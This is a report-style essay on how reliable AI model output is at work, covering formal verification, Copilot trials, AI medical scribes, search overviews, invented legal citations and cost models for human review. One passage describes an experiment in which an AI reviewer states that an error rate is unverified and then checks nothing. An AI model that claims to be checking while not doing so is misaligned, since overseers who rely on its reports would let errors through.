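- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is that exact statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

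The log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that one of these checkers finished checking the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

*The Twenty Lines*, by Artificial Wasteland, prints the statements that a person needs to read, which take up about twenty lines. The output was hundreds of thousands of times as long, and it is correct. A few days later another Anthropic employee, Luke Sernau, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, which also passed the checks. The first version's length made it harder to understand but no less dependable.

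The Bun rewrite had both a complete source and an automatic check, and the proof helps to separate their effects. An earlier project also had both. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to check a theorem that already had a published proof of 129 pages. The Riemann hypothesis had no proof to translate, so a good enough check can make up for a missing source, at least in mathematics, where a few lines can state exactly what counts as success.

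This is evidence about output that passes the check, not about how often a model produces such output. A single famous success doesn't show how many attempts at other problems failed. A company that uses a strict check might get no wrong answers from the model, but quite often it might not get an answer at all.

### Checks cover only what someone specified

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can pass a formal verifier without being checked for the right answer. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote solutions to simple programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using a method from earlier research. On one set of problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal statement of what the result should be. For those, the verifier had confirmed basic properties, such as that the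 program would eventually stop, but not that it would give the right answer.

The programs may have been correct. The example that Vempaty and colleagues copied from the earlier research also lacked such a statement, so the model was following its instructions. The mistake was treating the 99.1% as a measure of correctness.

A specification can also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that always returns 0 will pass, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Their own system requires each program to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another still failed tests that the model hadn't seen. The strictness also meant that few attempts succeeded from start to finish, only 535 of 6,870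 on the second set.

The Riemann statement needed the same care. The function equals zero at every negative even number, and the formal statement would be false if it didn't exclude these points. Two mathematicians noticed that its first public version lacked another clause, about the number 1, where the function is normally undefined but Lean has to give it a value. The omission turned out to be harmless, but Artificial Wasteland explains that if Lean's value had been zero, the statement would have been trivially false and no longer the Riemann hypothesis.

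Most software has no statement to prove that experts have studied for years. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. They work for a company that sells verification, but the numbers from Vempaty and colleagues support their argument. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes the remaining errors, where software runs normally but breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect these bugs because the software doesn't crash.

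Code can also work correctly and still not be good enough to use. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether the maintainers of real open-source projects would accept a model's changes, much as a client decides whether to accept a freelancer's work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest of the five models listed.

The company with the supplier contract could ask a model for a program that calculates when each invoice is due, along with a proof that the program follows the payment terms. If the contract says thirty days from the end of the month of receipt, but someone writes the specification as thirty days from receipt, the checker would accept a valid proof that the program meets that specification, and the company would pay nearly every invoice early.

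## Experience in organisations and reported failures

Researchers chose the tasks in all of those tests, but people at work choose their own and decide how carefully to check the results. Workplace trials show whether a model saves time under these conditions, but few measure whether the work was correct.

### Copilot in two government departments

In late 2024 the UK's Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to Word, Outlook, Excel, PowerPoint and the meeting software Teams. About 70% of them had volunteered, and the department chose the rest at random. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), relies mainly on diaries that 300 of the participants kept for a week. They recorded 1,424 uses, noting how long each took and how long they thought the job would have taken without Copilot.

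The department counted the time as a loss if the person didn't use the output, or did the job only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving for data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and for presentations from 0.8 hours to nothing.

The Department for Work and Pensions compared users with non-users. It gave Copilot to 3,549 office staff between October 2024 and March 2025, then surveyed 1,716 of them and 2,535 colleagues without it. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) adjusts for differences such as job type, grade and interest in AI. Both sets of savings rest on what staff reported:

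| Task | Business and Trade: hours saved per task | Work and Pensions: minutes saved per day |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.3 | 20 (with editing) |
| Summarising research | 0.8 | 24 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 0.7 | 9 |
| Searching for information | 0.7 | 26 |
| Data analysis | 0.6 | 15 (with coding) |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 25 |
| Presentations | 0 | Not listed |
| Scheduling | −0.6 | 19 |

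Drafting, the task on this list closest to open-ended generation, saved the most time at Business and Trade. That doesn't fit Voss's rule, but time saved is a poor measure of dependability, because a user can rewrite half of a flawed draft and still save an hour.

The two departments found opposite results for scheduling, which took longer with AI in one and less time in the other. Work and Pensions' average saving of 19 minutes a day is per task, across eight tasks. The eight savings add up to 155 minutes a day, but only 30% of users thought they saved more than an hour a day in total. The average also rose from 11 minutes to 19 when the analysts adjusted for interest in AI, so it depends heavily on their assumptions.

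### Observed work

The Department for Business and Trade also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst then scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Emailing the results to senior staff | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
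| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Putting the analysis on a slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |

The department concluded that bias had probably had little effect on the diaries, because the observed sessions showed similar trends. The results were similar for summaries and emails, but not for data analysis, where diary keepers reported saving 36 minutes per task and the people observed were slower and less accurate with Copilot. The people observed also made slides nearly eight minutes faster with Copilot, but the slides were much worse. The department warns that differences in skill could explain some of the gaps, since each observed average comes from only two or three people.

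Copilot did well on the first two tasks and badly on the other two, which depended on calculation. All four turned a larger source into something smaller, so length can't explain the difference. The sessions took place in early 2025, so the results for spreadsheets and slides are probably out of date.

Meeting summaries were the most common use in the diaries, but the department couldn't fit one into an observed session. At Work and Pensions, 85% of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good. People who attended a meeting can judge its notes from memory, but a colleague who missed it has to rely on them and can't easily tell what they left out.

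In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomly gave Copilot to half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. They used Microsoft's software logs, rather than self-reports, to measure how the workers spent their time over six months. Those with access spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. For workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31%. Weaker evidence suggested that regular users finished documents 5% to 25% faster.

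Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* describes a 2026 revision that puts the saving for users at about two hours a week, or 17%. The revision counts as a user anyone who used the tool in the second half of the trial, even occasionally. The saving for everyone with access barely changed, at 1.4 hours. The 20,000 staff in the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* reported saving 26 minutes a day, or more than two hours a week, across all their work.

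Workers used Copilot most often in Teams, where it can summarise meetings, but they spent as long in meetings as before. People usually write up a meeting after it ends, so this doesn't show that the summaries were poor. Dillon and colleagues, most of whom work for Microsoft, could not see the content of any work, so they would have counted an email written in half the usual time as a success even if it gave a wrong date.

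### Notes of medical visits

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, offer better evidence because doctors have checked the drafts for errors. The time savings are modest. Pennic (2026), in *JAMA Study*, describes research on 8,581 clinicians at five American health systems, 1,809 of whom had adopted a scribe. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours.

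*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts from their own clinics. They rated each error for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The last column counts ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5.

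| Error | Notes affected | Notes with a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real detail wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Biased content or omission | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no errors, while 19 (5.3%) had at least one that posed a serious risk. One of these wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a scan that the doctor had discussed. In a less serious error, a draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. If the same rate applied to all 7,545 drafts, about 400 would have contained a serious error.

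Omissions were the most common error, as in the study by Asgari and colleagues, but here they accounted for slightly fewer of the serious errors than hallucinations did. This may be partly because these physicians relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, whereas Asgari's doctors compared each note with a transcript. A doctor who has forgotten a remark won't notice that the note lacks it. Topaz, the nurse-researcher quoted in The Hospitalist, says omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads well.

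The physicians were supposed to correct the drafts, but they left 15% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. Many of those probably needed no changes. Taylor and colleagues didn't track which errors remained in patients' final records, so the 5.3% rate applies only to the drafts.

In a direct comparison published in April 2026, clinicians' notes scored higher than AI scribes' notes for each of five standardised visits. According to UW Medicine, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote the notes from recordings, and 30 raters scored them without knowing who or what had written each one. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale. The clinicians had no patient to attend to, so their notes may have been better than those they write in a busy clinic.

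Some mistakes start before the model summarises anything. Doctors at a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that their AI scribe turned the drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", the Dutch for plant care. It also advised one patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described having had cancer. The first error came from speech recognition, and better summarising wouldn't prevent it, just as it wouldn't prevent text being misread from a badly scanned invoice. The clinic still cut its documentation time by about 30% per visit.

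### Google's AI Overviews

Google puts AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. At the request of the *New York Times*, the start-up Oumi tested them with the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The newspaper's article, reprinted as Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, gives the results before and after Google moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3:

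| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers not fully supported by their links | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported, calculated from the first two rows | 54% | 40% |

The answers became more accurate but harder to check. These are separate measures, since an overview is correct if it answers the question, but fully supported only if the sources back every claim, including background facts the user didn't ask for. The sources supported 67% of individual claims.

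Oumi may also have overestimated the share of unsupported answers. It compared each overview only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so a fact elsewhere on the same page counted as unsupported, even though a reader checking the answer could still find it there. It also left out overviews whose links did not point to specific passages.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on Google's own corrected version. This addresses the objection about wrong answers but not the one about what people search for, so the 91% figure can't be applied to everyday searches. The article nevertheless multiplies the error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate would be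 right only if every search produced an overview and was as hard as a SimpleQA question.

Other critics objected that AI models had graded the answers, GPT-5 for correctness and Oumi's own model for whether the sources supported them. Oumi, which uses the study to promote its tools, checked its model by hand on only 25 accurate overviews and found few mistakes. That sample is too small for a precise error rate, but the model would have to be very inconsistent to explain a rise from 37% to 56%.

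One of the article's examples is a reading error on a grounded task. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the right page, which listed him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. In another example, Google accurately repeated a false claim from its source. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcaster, published a post saying he had won an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google named him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists.

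### Why use does not prove dependability

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites one survey in which most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work, and another in which 96% of law firms' summer associates do, up from 80% a year earlier. These figures would be some evidence that the tools are dependable if people kept using only tools that worked.

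But other things also affect how much people use these tools. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, the average worker with access used Copilot in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted use better than their earlier work patterns did, which suggests that training and management matter a great deal. People also use models for tasks that the models do badly. The diary keepers at Business and Trade recorded 81 uses for presentations, but were satisfied with only 54% of them and saved no time on average.

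Surveys can't easily measure losses from errors either, because people can report only the errors they notice. In the same diaries, 22% of staff said they had seen Copilot present false or misleading information as fact, and 43% said they had not. The rest were unsure, hadn't used it or didn't answer.

The 22% is the share of users who noticed a hallucination, not the share of answers that contained one. Staff took an average of 72 actions with Copilot over the three months, perhaps 40 of them before they filled in the diary. If each action had independently had a 1% chance of producing a hallucination that the user noticed, about a third of users would have noticed at least one by then. The diaries therefore suggest that users noticed a hallucination in roughly 1% of actions or fewer. They don't show how many hallucinations users missed, and some staff admitted that they didn't check everything,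 especially work they weren't going to share.

### Invented citations

The best-documented failures are in court filings. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of legal decisions about filings with AI-invented material. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes, so the total is weak evidence about law firms. Charlotin himself thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

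Nobody can turn the total into an error rate without knowing how many filings people prepared with AI. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, states that the database covers neither all fake citations nor all use of AI in court. What it records depends on four things:

recorded cases = uses × error rate × share of errors the user misses × share of those that a court identifies and the database includes

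The database has 1,273 cases from the first three quarters of 2026. That would be 1.3% of AI-assisted documents if people had filed 100,000 of them in that time, or about 0.01% if they had filed 10 million.

The trend is a little more informative. The count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. If the use of AI in filings grew over the same period, the rate per AI-assisted filing fell faster than the count. Lawyers may also be checking more, and the database may not yet include some recent cases. Губайловский's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study that supports Charlotin's explanation. The study found that the newest models almost never invent references.

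*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited documents instead of collecting complaints. It checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025 alone. That is 0.13% of all the references in the audit, and a larger share of those from 2025. This rate covers papers written with and without AI, after any checking by their authors, so it measures how much invented material remains in papers, not how often a model invents it. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the invented citations.

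Invented citations are also easier to detect than false descriptions of real sources, an error that remained common in HalluHard even with search. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who had used AI to revise a brief that turned out to contain invented quotations. The lawyer's corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The number of fake cases could therefore fall while false descriptions of real ones remain as common or even increase.

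### Consultants, a chatbot and news alerts

Consulting firms have made the same mistake as lawyers. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a roughly A$440,000 report to the Australian government, after an academic noticed references to works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI* (June 2026) reported that a publication by another large firm was full of AI hallucinations. Both reports were public, so outsiders could look up the references, which they can't do for an internal strategy memo.

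A company can also be liable for its chatbot's false answers. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, although the page it linked to showed that the airline didn't allow this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its website and ordered it to pay about C$800. The chatbot may well have used technology older than large language models, since the conversation took place in November 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release. People nevertheless often cite the case as a warning about language models.

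Apple's summaries of news alerts are a clearer failure. In December 2024 its software condensed BBC notifications into a false headline saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps. Voss's rule would have classed this as a good use, because the software had the source and its output was shorter. But each notification was only about a line long, which left little to condense and little context to prevent a misreading.

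The BBC could spot this error because it knew what it had published, and the false claim was about a famous suspect. Probably no one would have complained if the software had dropped the word "alleged" from a story about someone obscure, or left out the most important of five alerts. Collections of incidents therefore contain many inventions and few omissions, although doctors who check AI notes against what was said find more omissions.

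## How the evidence should shape deployment decisions

Checking would have prevented most of those published failures, but checking also costs money. Whether it is worth paying for depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that an item, such as an invoice, contains an error.
- *d* is the chance that a reviewer catches the error.
- *c* is the cost of reviewing one item.
- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches.

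Without review, a company can expect to lose *p* × *L* on each item. With review it pays *c*, and it still loses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* to the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper when

c + p(1 − d)L < pL, which simplifies to p × d × L > c.

The left side of the second inequality is the loss that review prevents. If correcting a caught error costs *r*, then *L* − *r* replaces *L*.

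### An illustrative example: 5,000 invoices

Suppose a 0.5% error rate on each of twelve fields leaves an error in 5.84% of the company's invoices (*p*). A reviewer costs $0.50 per invoice (*c*) and catches 80% of the errors (*d*). Review saves money when an uncaught error costs more than *c*/(*p* × *d*), or about $10.70.

Reviewing all 5,000 invoices costs $2,500 and reduces the number with an uncaught error from 292 to 58. If each error costs $5, review prevents a loss of about $1,170, so the company should skip it. If each costs $50, review prevents a loss of about $11,700.

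The company could also enter the invoices by hand. Gosmar and Zenezini (2026), in *MADP*, describe an invoice system in which people took about 45 seconds to review a document that the software had flagged, compared with about 120 seconds to process an invoice without it. At $40 an hour, those times cost $0.50 and $1.33. Gosmar is head of AI at Tesisquare, an Italian company, and was testing his own system, so the real difference may be smaller. The three options cost, per invoice:

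- model alone: m + pL
- model with review: m + c + p(1 − d)L
- by hand: h + p_h × L

Here *m* is the cost of running the model, *h* is the cost of manual work and *p_h* is the manual error rate. If the model costs 2 cents per invoice and people never make mistakes, the model alone is cheapest when an error costs less than $10.70, the model with review is cheapest from there to about $70, and manual entry is cheapest above that. If people got even 1.2% of invoices wrong, manual entry would never be cheapest.

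Set-up can cost more than the model saves. Before counting errors, using the model with review saves $0.81 per invoice compared with manual entry. A $5,000 set-up cost adds $1 per invoice over a batch of 5,000, so the project would lose money unless the company used the system for more than one batch.

### An illustrative example: a market report without sources

Now suppose the company asks a model for a market report and supplies no sources. The report makes 40 factual claims, and one in five is wrong. An analyst who costs $1 a minute needs 10 minutes to find and read a source for each claim. The 10 minutes is a guess. The students who checked HalluHard's answers took about five minutes per claim, but they had citations to start from. The analyst catches 80% of the wrong claims and takes 15 minutes to correct each one. Writing the report from scratch would take the same analyst ten hours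 and leave 1% of the claims wrong.

| Method | Cost of the analyst's time | Wrong claims left |
|---|---|---|
| Model, unchecked | $0 | 8 |
| Model, every claim checked | $400 for checking + $96 for corrections = $496 | 1.6 |
| Written by hand | $600 | 0.4 |

With these numbers, the unchecked report is cheapest if a wrong claim costs less than $77.50, and writing by hand is cheapest if a wrong claim costs more than about $87. Having a model write the report and a person check it is cheapest only between those figures. Checking every claim takes almost as long as doing the research, which removes most of the benefit of using the model.

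A fourth method does much better. The analyst spends three hours collecting good sources, and the model must write from them and quote a passage for every claim. Suppose this reduces wrong claims to one in twenty and checking time to two minutes per claim. The report then costs $284 and has 0.4 wrong claims left, as many as the handwritten report, which costs more than twice as much. In this example, the sources save more by making claims quicker to check ($320) than by reducing corrections ($72).

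### Splitting a job into tasks

Most business processes involve several tasks. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Practical Guide to Gaining Value From LLMs*, Ramakrishnan, a professor of the practice at MIT's business school, recommends that companies split a process into its tasks and test each one against a "generative AI cost equation". Companies would then pilot the tasks that pass, making changes until the results are good enough.

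Open Practice Library's *Generative AI Cost Equation* lists three costs to add up: using the model, adapting it to the task, and detecting and fixing its errors. Using AI for the task makes economic sense if the total is lower than the cost of doing the work without it. Many pilots leave out the third cost because it falls on employees who are already on the payroll. The list itself omits the loss from undetected errors, which may be the largest cost when the document is a contract.

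Renewing a supplier contract, for example, involves finding the notice date, summarising the terms, checking the law, planning the negotiation and writing to the supplier. A model could find the notice date almost unaided but be a poor choice for checking the law, so a single verdict on using AI for contracts would be wrong for at least one of these tasks.

Newer economic work puts even more weight on checking. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the costs of using AI in computer security, identifies accuracy and the cost of correcting errors as the decisive factors, rather than the price of the AI model. Accuracy also matters more than price in the invoice example. If an error costs $50 and a person reviews every invoice, a model that costs twice as much but makes half as many errors adds 2 cents per invoice and saves 29 cents.

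Checking also limits how much time a model can save. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI's GDPval test, in which an expert needs an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If an expert reviews every attempt, even an instant and perfect model can't make the work more than 3.7 times as fast.

Lijo also suggests dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors, which gives the time lost per error at which the tool stops being worth using. In an experiment with GPT-4, an old model, consultants using the model on a task chosen to be hard for it finished 11.5 minutes sooner than a control group but were 24.5 percentage points more likely to be wrong. The tool was worth using only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that.

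In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) sort all work by how much it costs to automate and how much it costs to verify. They call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone", because each company gains by using the output unchecked while others bear much of the risk. They also warn that people learn to spot errors by doing routine work, so a company that automates its junior jobs may later run out of good reviewers. In the cost model, *d* would then fall over the years. Their argument is theoretical, and it is too early to tell whether this is happening.

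### How often people catch errors

The 80% in both examples is an assumption, though a common one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food benefits, also assumes that people correct 80% of the real errors that software flags.

Experiments show that people catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check companies' greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from the companies' reports. They told the workers that AI had extracted the figures, but had planted the errors themselves. The workers caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell. When spotting an error required applying the rules about which emissions to count, they caught only 31%.

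A wrong payment code is like those rule errors, because the reviewer has to understand the rule to see the mistake. If reviewers catch only 31% of the errors on the company's invoices, review saves money only if an uncaught error costs more than about $27.60.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers made no difference, although the bonus was only £0.75. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Workers who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer.

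Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. A useful system makes far fewer errors than that, and people tend to miss rare things. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students looked for cancerous cells in pictures of blood. When only 10% of the pictures showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate slightly, because most of them made the same mistake.

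The blood cell result may not apply to invoices. Many of the cell pictures were probably hard to classify, and someone who knows that 90% of cells are healthy will be right more often by calling a doubtful one healthy. A wrong total on an invoice is not ambiguous in that way. But *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* found a similar effect in a visual search, where people accepted a computer's false suggestions more often as its suggestions became more accurate. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when the first three figures were all correct, though three may be too few to make anyone complacent.

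Reviewers of a good system therefore probably catch a smaller share of its errors, and there are fewer errors to catch, so the case for review is weaker on both counts. If the share of invoices with errors fell by half and reviewers caught only 50% of them, review would save money only when an error cost more than about $34.

In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users described checking less when they were in a hurry or the stakes seemed low, sometimes without noticing. One started checking again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that people comparing faces did much worse when the AI's advice was wrong, and cites early evidence that people rely on such advice less if they make their own decision before seeing it. Deciding first would raise *d*, but it would also raise *c* to nearly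 the cost of doing the work by hand, so it makes sense only for a few important decisions.

Human review can work well when errors are common and the reviewer knows the subject. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition in healthcare, cites research in which clinicians' editing reduced significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, equivalent to catching about 88% of them.

The evidence conflicts on whether omissions are harder for people to catch than other errors. *For the record* reports that they may be, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

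### AI reviewers

Using a second model as the reviewer makes *c* very small, so review can be worthwhile even if it catches few errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which matter because a person has to look into each one.

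Fox and colleagues removed, added or altered a fact in medical notes, then counted how often AI judges scored the flawed note lower than the same note without the flaw. The judges did so for 79% to 94% of the additions and alterations, depending on the design, but for only 50% to 63% of the omissions, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the judge differently or taking several votes didn't help much.

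Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help. But the better of two versions, which was the best method Fox and colleagues found, caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

AI reviewers can also rely too heavily on the error rate they are given. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told it the true rate, no wrong figures got through. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. A company should therefore decide in advance what an AI reviewer must check, instead of leaving that to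 the model.

### Making errors rarer and easier to see

Supplying the source reduces *p*, as the tests with and without search showed, and usually reduces *c* too, because the reviewer knows where to look. The choice of software also matters. In a small test using questions about a set of documents, *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 2 of 15 answers from Google's NotebookLM, 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini.

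Requiring a quoted passage for each answer can raise *d* and lower *c*. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this with people checking whether the court papers in debt cases met a list of requirements. An AI assistant suggested answers and cited the relevant passages. With its help, reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and they were 24% to 34% faster on most requirements.

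Ordinary code should check that each quotation appears in the document. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, the model that missed the swapped entries also gave page numbers for two random pieces of text that weren't in the documents. This check won't catch a real quotation taken from the wrong clause, or anything a summary left out.

Turning part of the summary into an extraction is a better way to handle omissions. The company can list the ten clauses it always needs to know about, such as renewal, notice and liability, and require an entry for each. If the model doesn't find a notice period, the entry reads "not found", whereas a summary could leave it out without the reader noticing. The list doesn't cover unusual clauses that nobody thought to include.

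Allowing the model to answer "not found" reduces *p*, the chance of a wrong entry, but someone then has to fill the gap. If filling it costs $1.33 in staff time and a wrong entry costs $50, the model should answer only when the chance of error is below 2.7%, and few models' confidence estimates are that precise.

Ordinary code can check the totals and dates on every invoice at almost no cost. In Gosmar and Zenezini's test on 100 documents, a model that read the PDFs directly got every required field right in 60% of them. Software that sorted the documents, split them up and converted them to structured text raised this to 90%. Code checks and automatic improvements to the prompts raised it to 92.5%, and human corrections raised it to 98.5%. Preparing the documents helped far more than checking the results, though the sample was small.

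Their system treats fields that pass the checks as almost certainly right. That is reasonable for the amounts in a sum, but the supplier's bank account number could still be wrong.

A company can also reduce *L* even if the model doesn't improve. It can have a person approve every payment above a certain amount, or hold payments for a day so that someone can cancel them.

### Sending doubtful items to people

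Reviewing only the doubtful invoices reduces the average *c*. Suppose software can sort the 5,000 invoices into 3,500 that look safe, of which 1% contain an error, and 1,500 doubtful ones that contain the other 257 errors. Reviewing only the doubtful ones costs $750 instead of $2,500 and leaves 86 uncaught errors instead of 58. It is the better policy unless an uncaught error costs more than about $62. Reviewers may also miss fewer errors than this estimate assumes, because 17% of the doubtful invoices contain one and reviewers are less likely to miss errors when they are common.

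Models' own statements of confidence are a poor guide to which outputs can be approved automatically, according to *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at the Singapore bank OCBC, tested two small models on invoices and advertising order forms. When they allowed at most 10% of the automatically approved fields to be wrong, they could use the models' stated confidence to approve only 0.1% to 7.0% of all fields. Asking a model five times and comparing the answers was no better, because it often gave the same wrong answer every time.

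Jin and colleagues then built a separate score based on whether the print is legible, whether the value is where that field usually appears, whether it passes code checks and whether a second model agrees. One strong warning sign was that the value didn't appear anywhere on the page. With this score they could approve 49% to 72% of fields under the same 10% error limit. That is a large improvement, but the limit is much too loose for payments. If one field in ten were wrong, 72% of invoices with twelve fields would contain at least one error.

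Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, met a stricter standard with a similar score. Of the invoice fields with the highest reliability scores, 99.1% were right, compared with about 73% of all fields. Kumar works for Perfios, a financial software company.

Two products with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The cut-off for sending documents to people also matters. In *DocHRL* (2026), which used image classifiers to sort documents, the worst cut-off cost about three to four times as much as the best.

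### Audits and model changes

These calculations require the company's own *p* and *d*, which published benchmarks can't supply. The company can estimate *p* by having someone carefully check a random sample of finished items, including those the software approved. The sample should include every large supplier, since a model can misread one supplier's date format on every invoice. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), a guide to extracting data from insurance claims, also suggests tracking how often each field is filled in. A sudden drop can reveal a systematic failure before anyone checks the values.

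The company can estimate *d* by planting known errors among the items and counting how many the reviewers accept. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists this figure among the things every review policy should measure. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In a second experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people looked for cancerous cells in pictures, 20% of which showed one. People missed fewer of these cells when half of the test pictures they got feedback on showed one, but they also raised more false alarms.

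Stopping review altogether requires much more evidence than one good month. Lijo applies to AI a standard statistical rule for showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below some limit. The number of items checked must be about three divided by that limit, and none can contain an error. If an uncaught error costs $50, reviewing the company's invoices costs more than it saves when fewer than 1.25% contain an error, so the company would need about 240 invoices in a row without one. A system with errors in only 0.5% of invoices would pass that test 30% of the time. A larger sample that allows a few errors is less likely to fail a good system.

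The company should repeat these tests whenever the model changes. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* warns that a new version can change results substantially, and newer models did not always do better on FACTS. A fixed set of 200 invoices with known answers would reveal a rise in the error rate from 6% to 15%, but not from 6% to 7%.

### Eight business tasks

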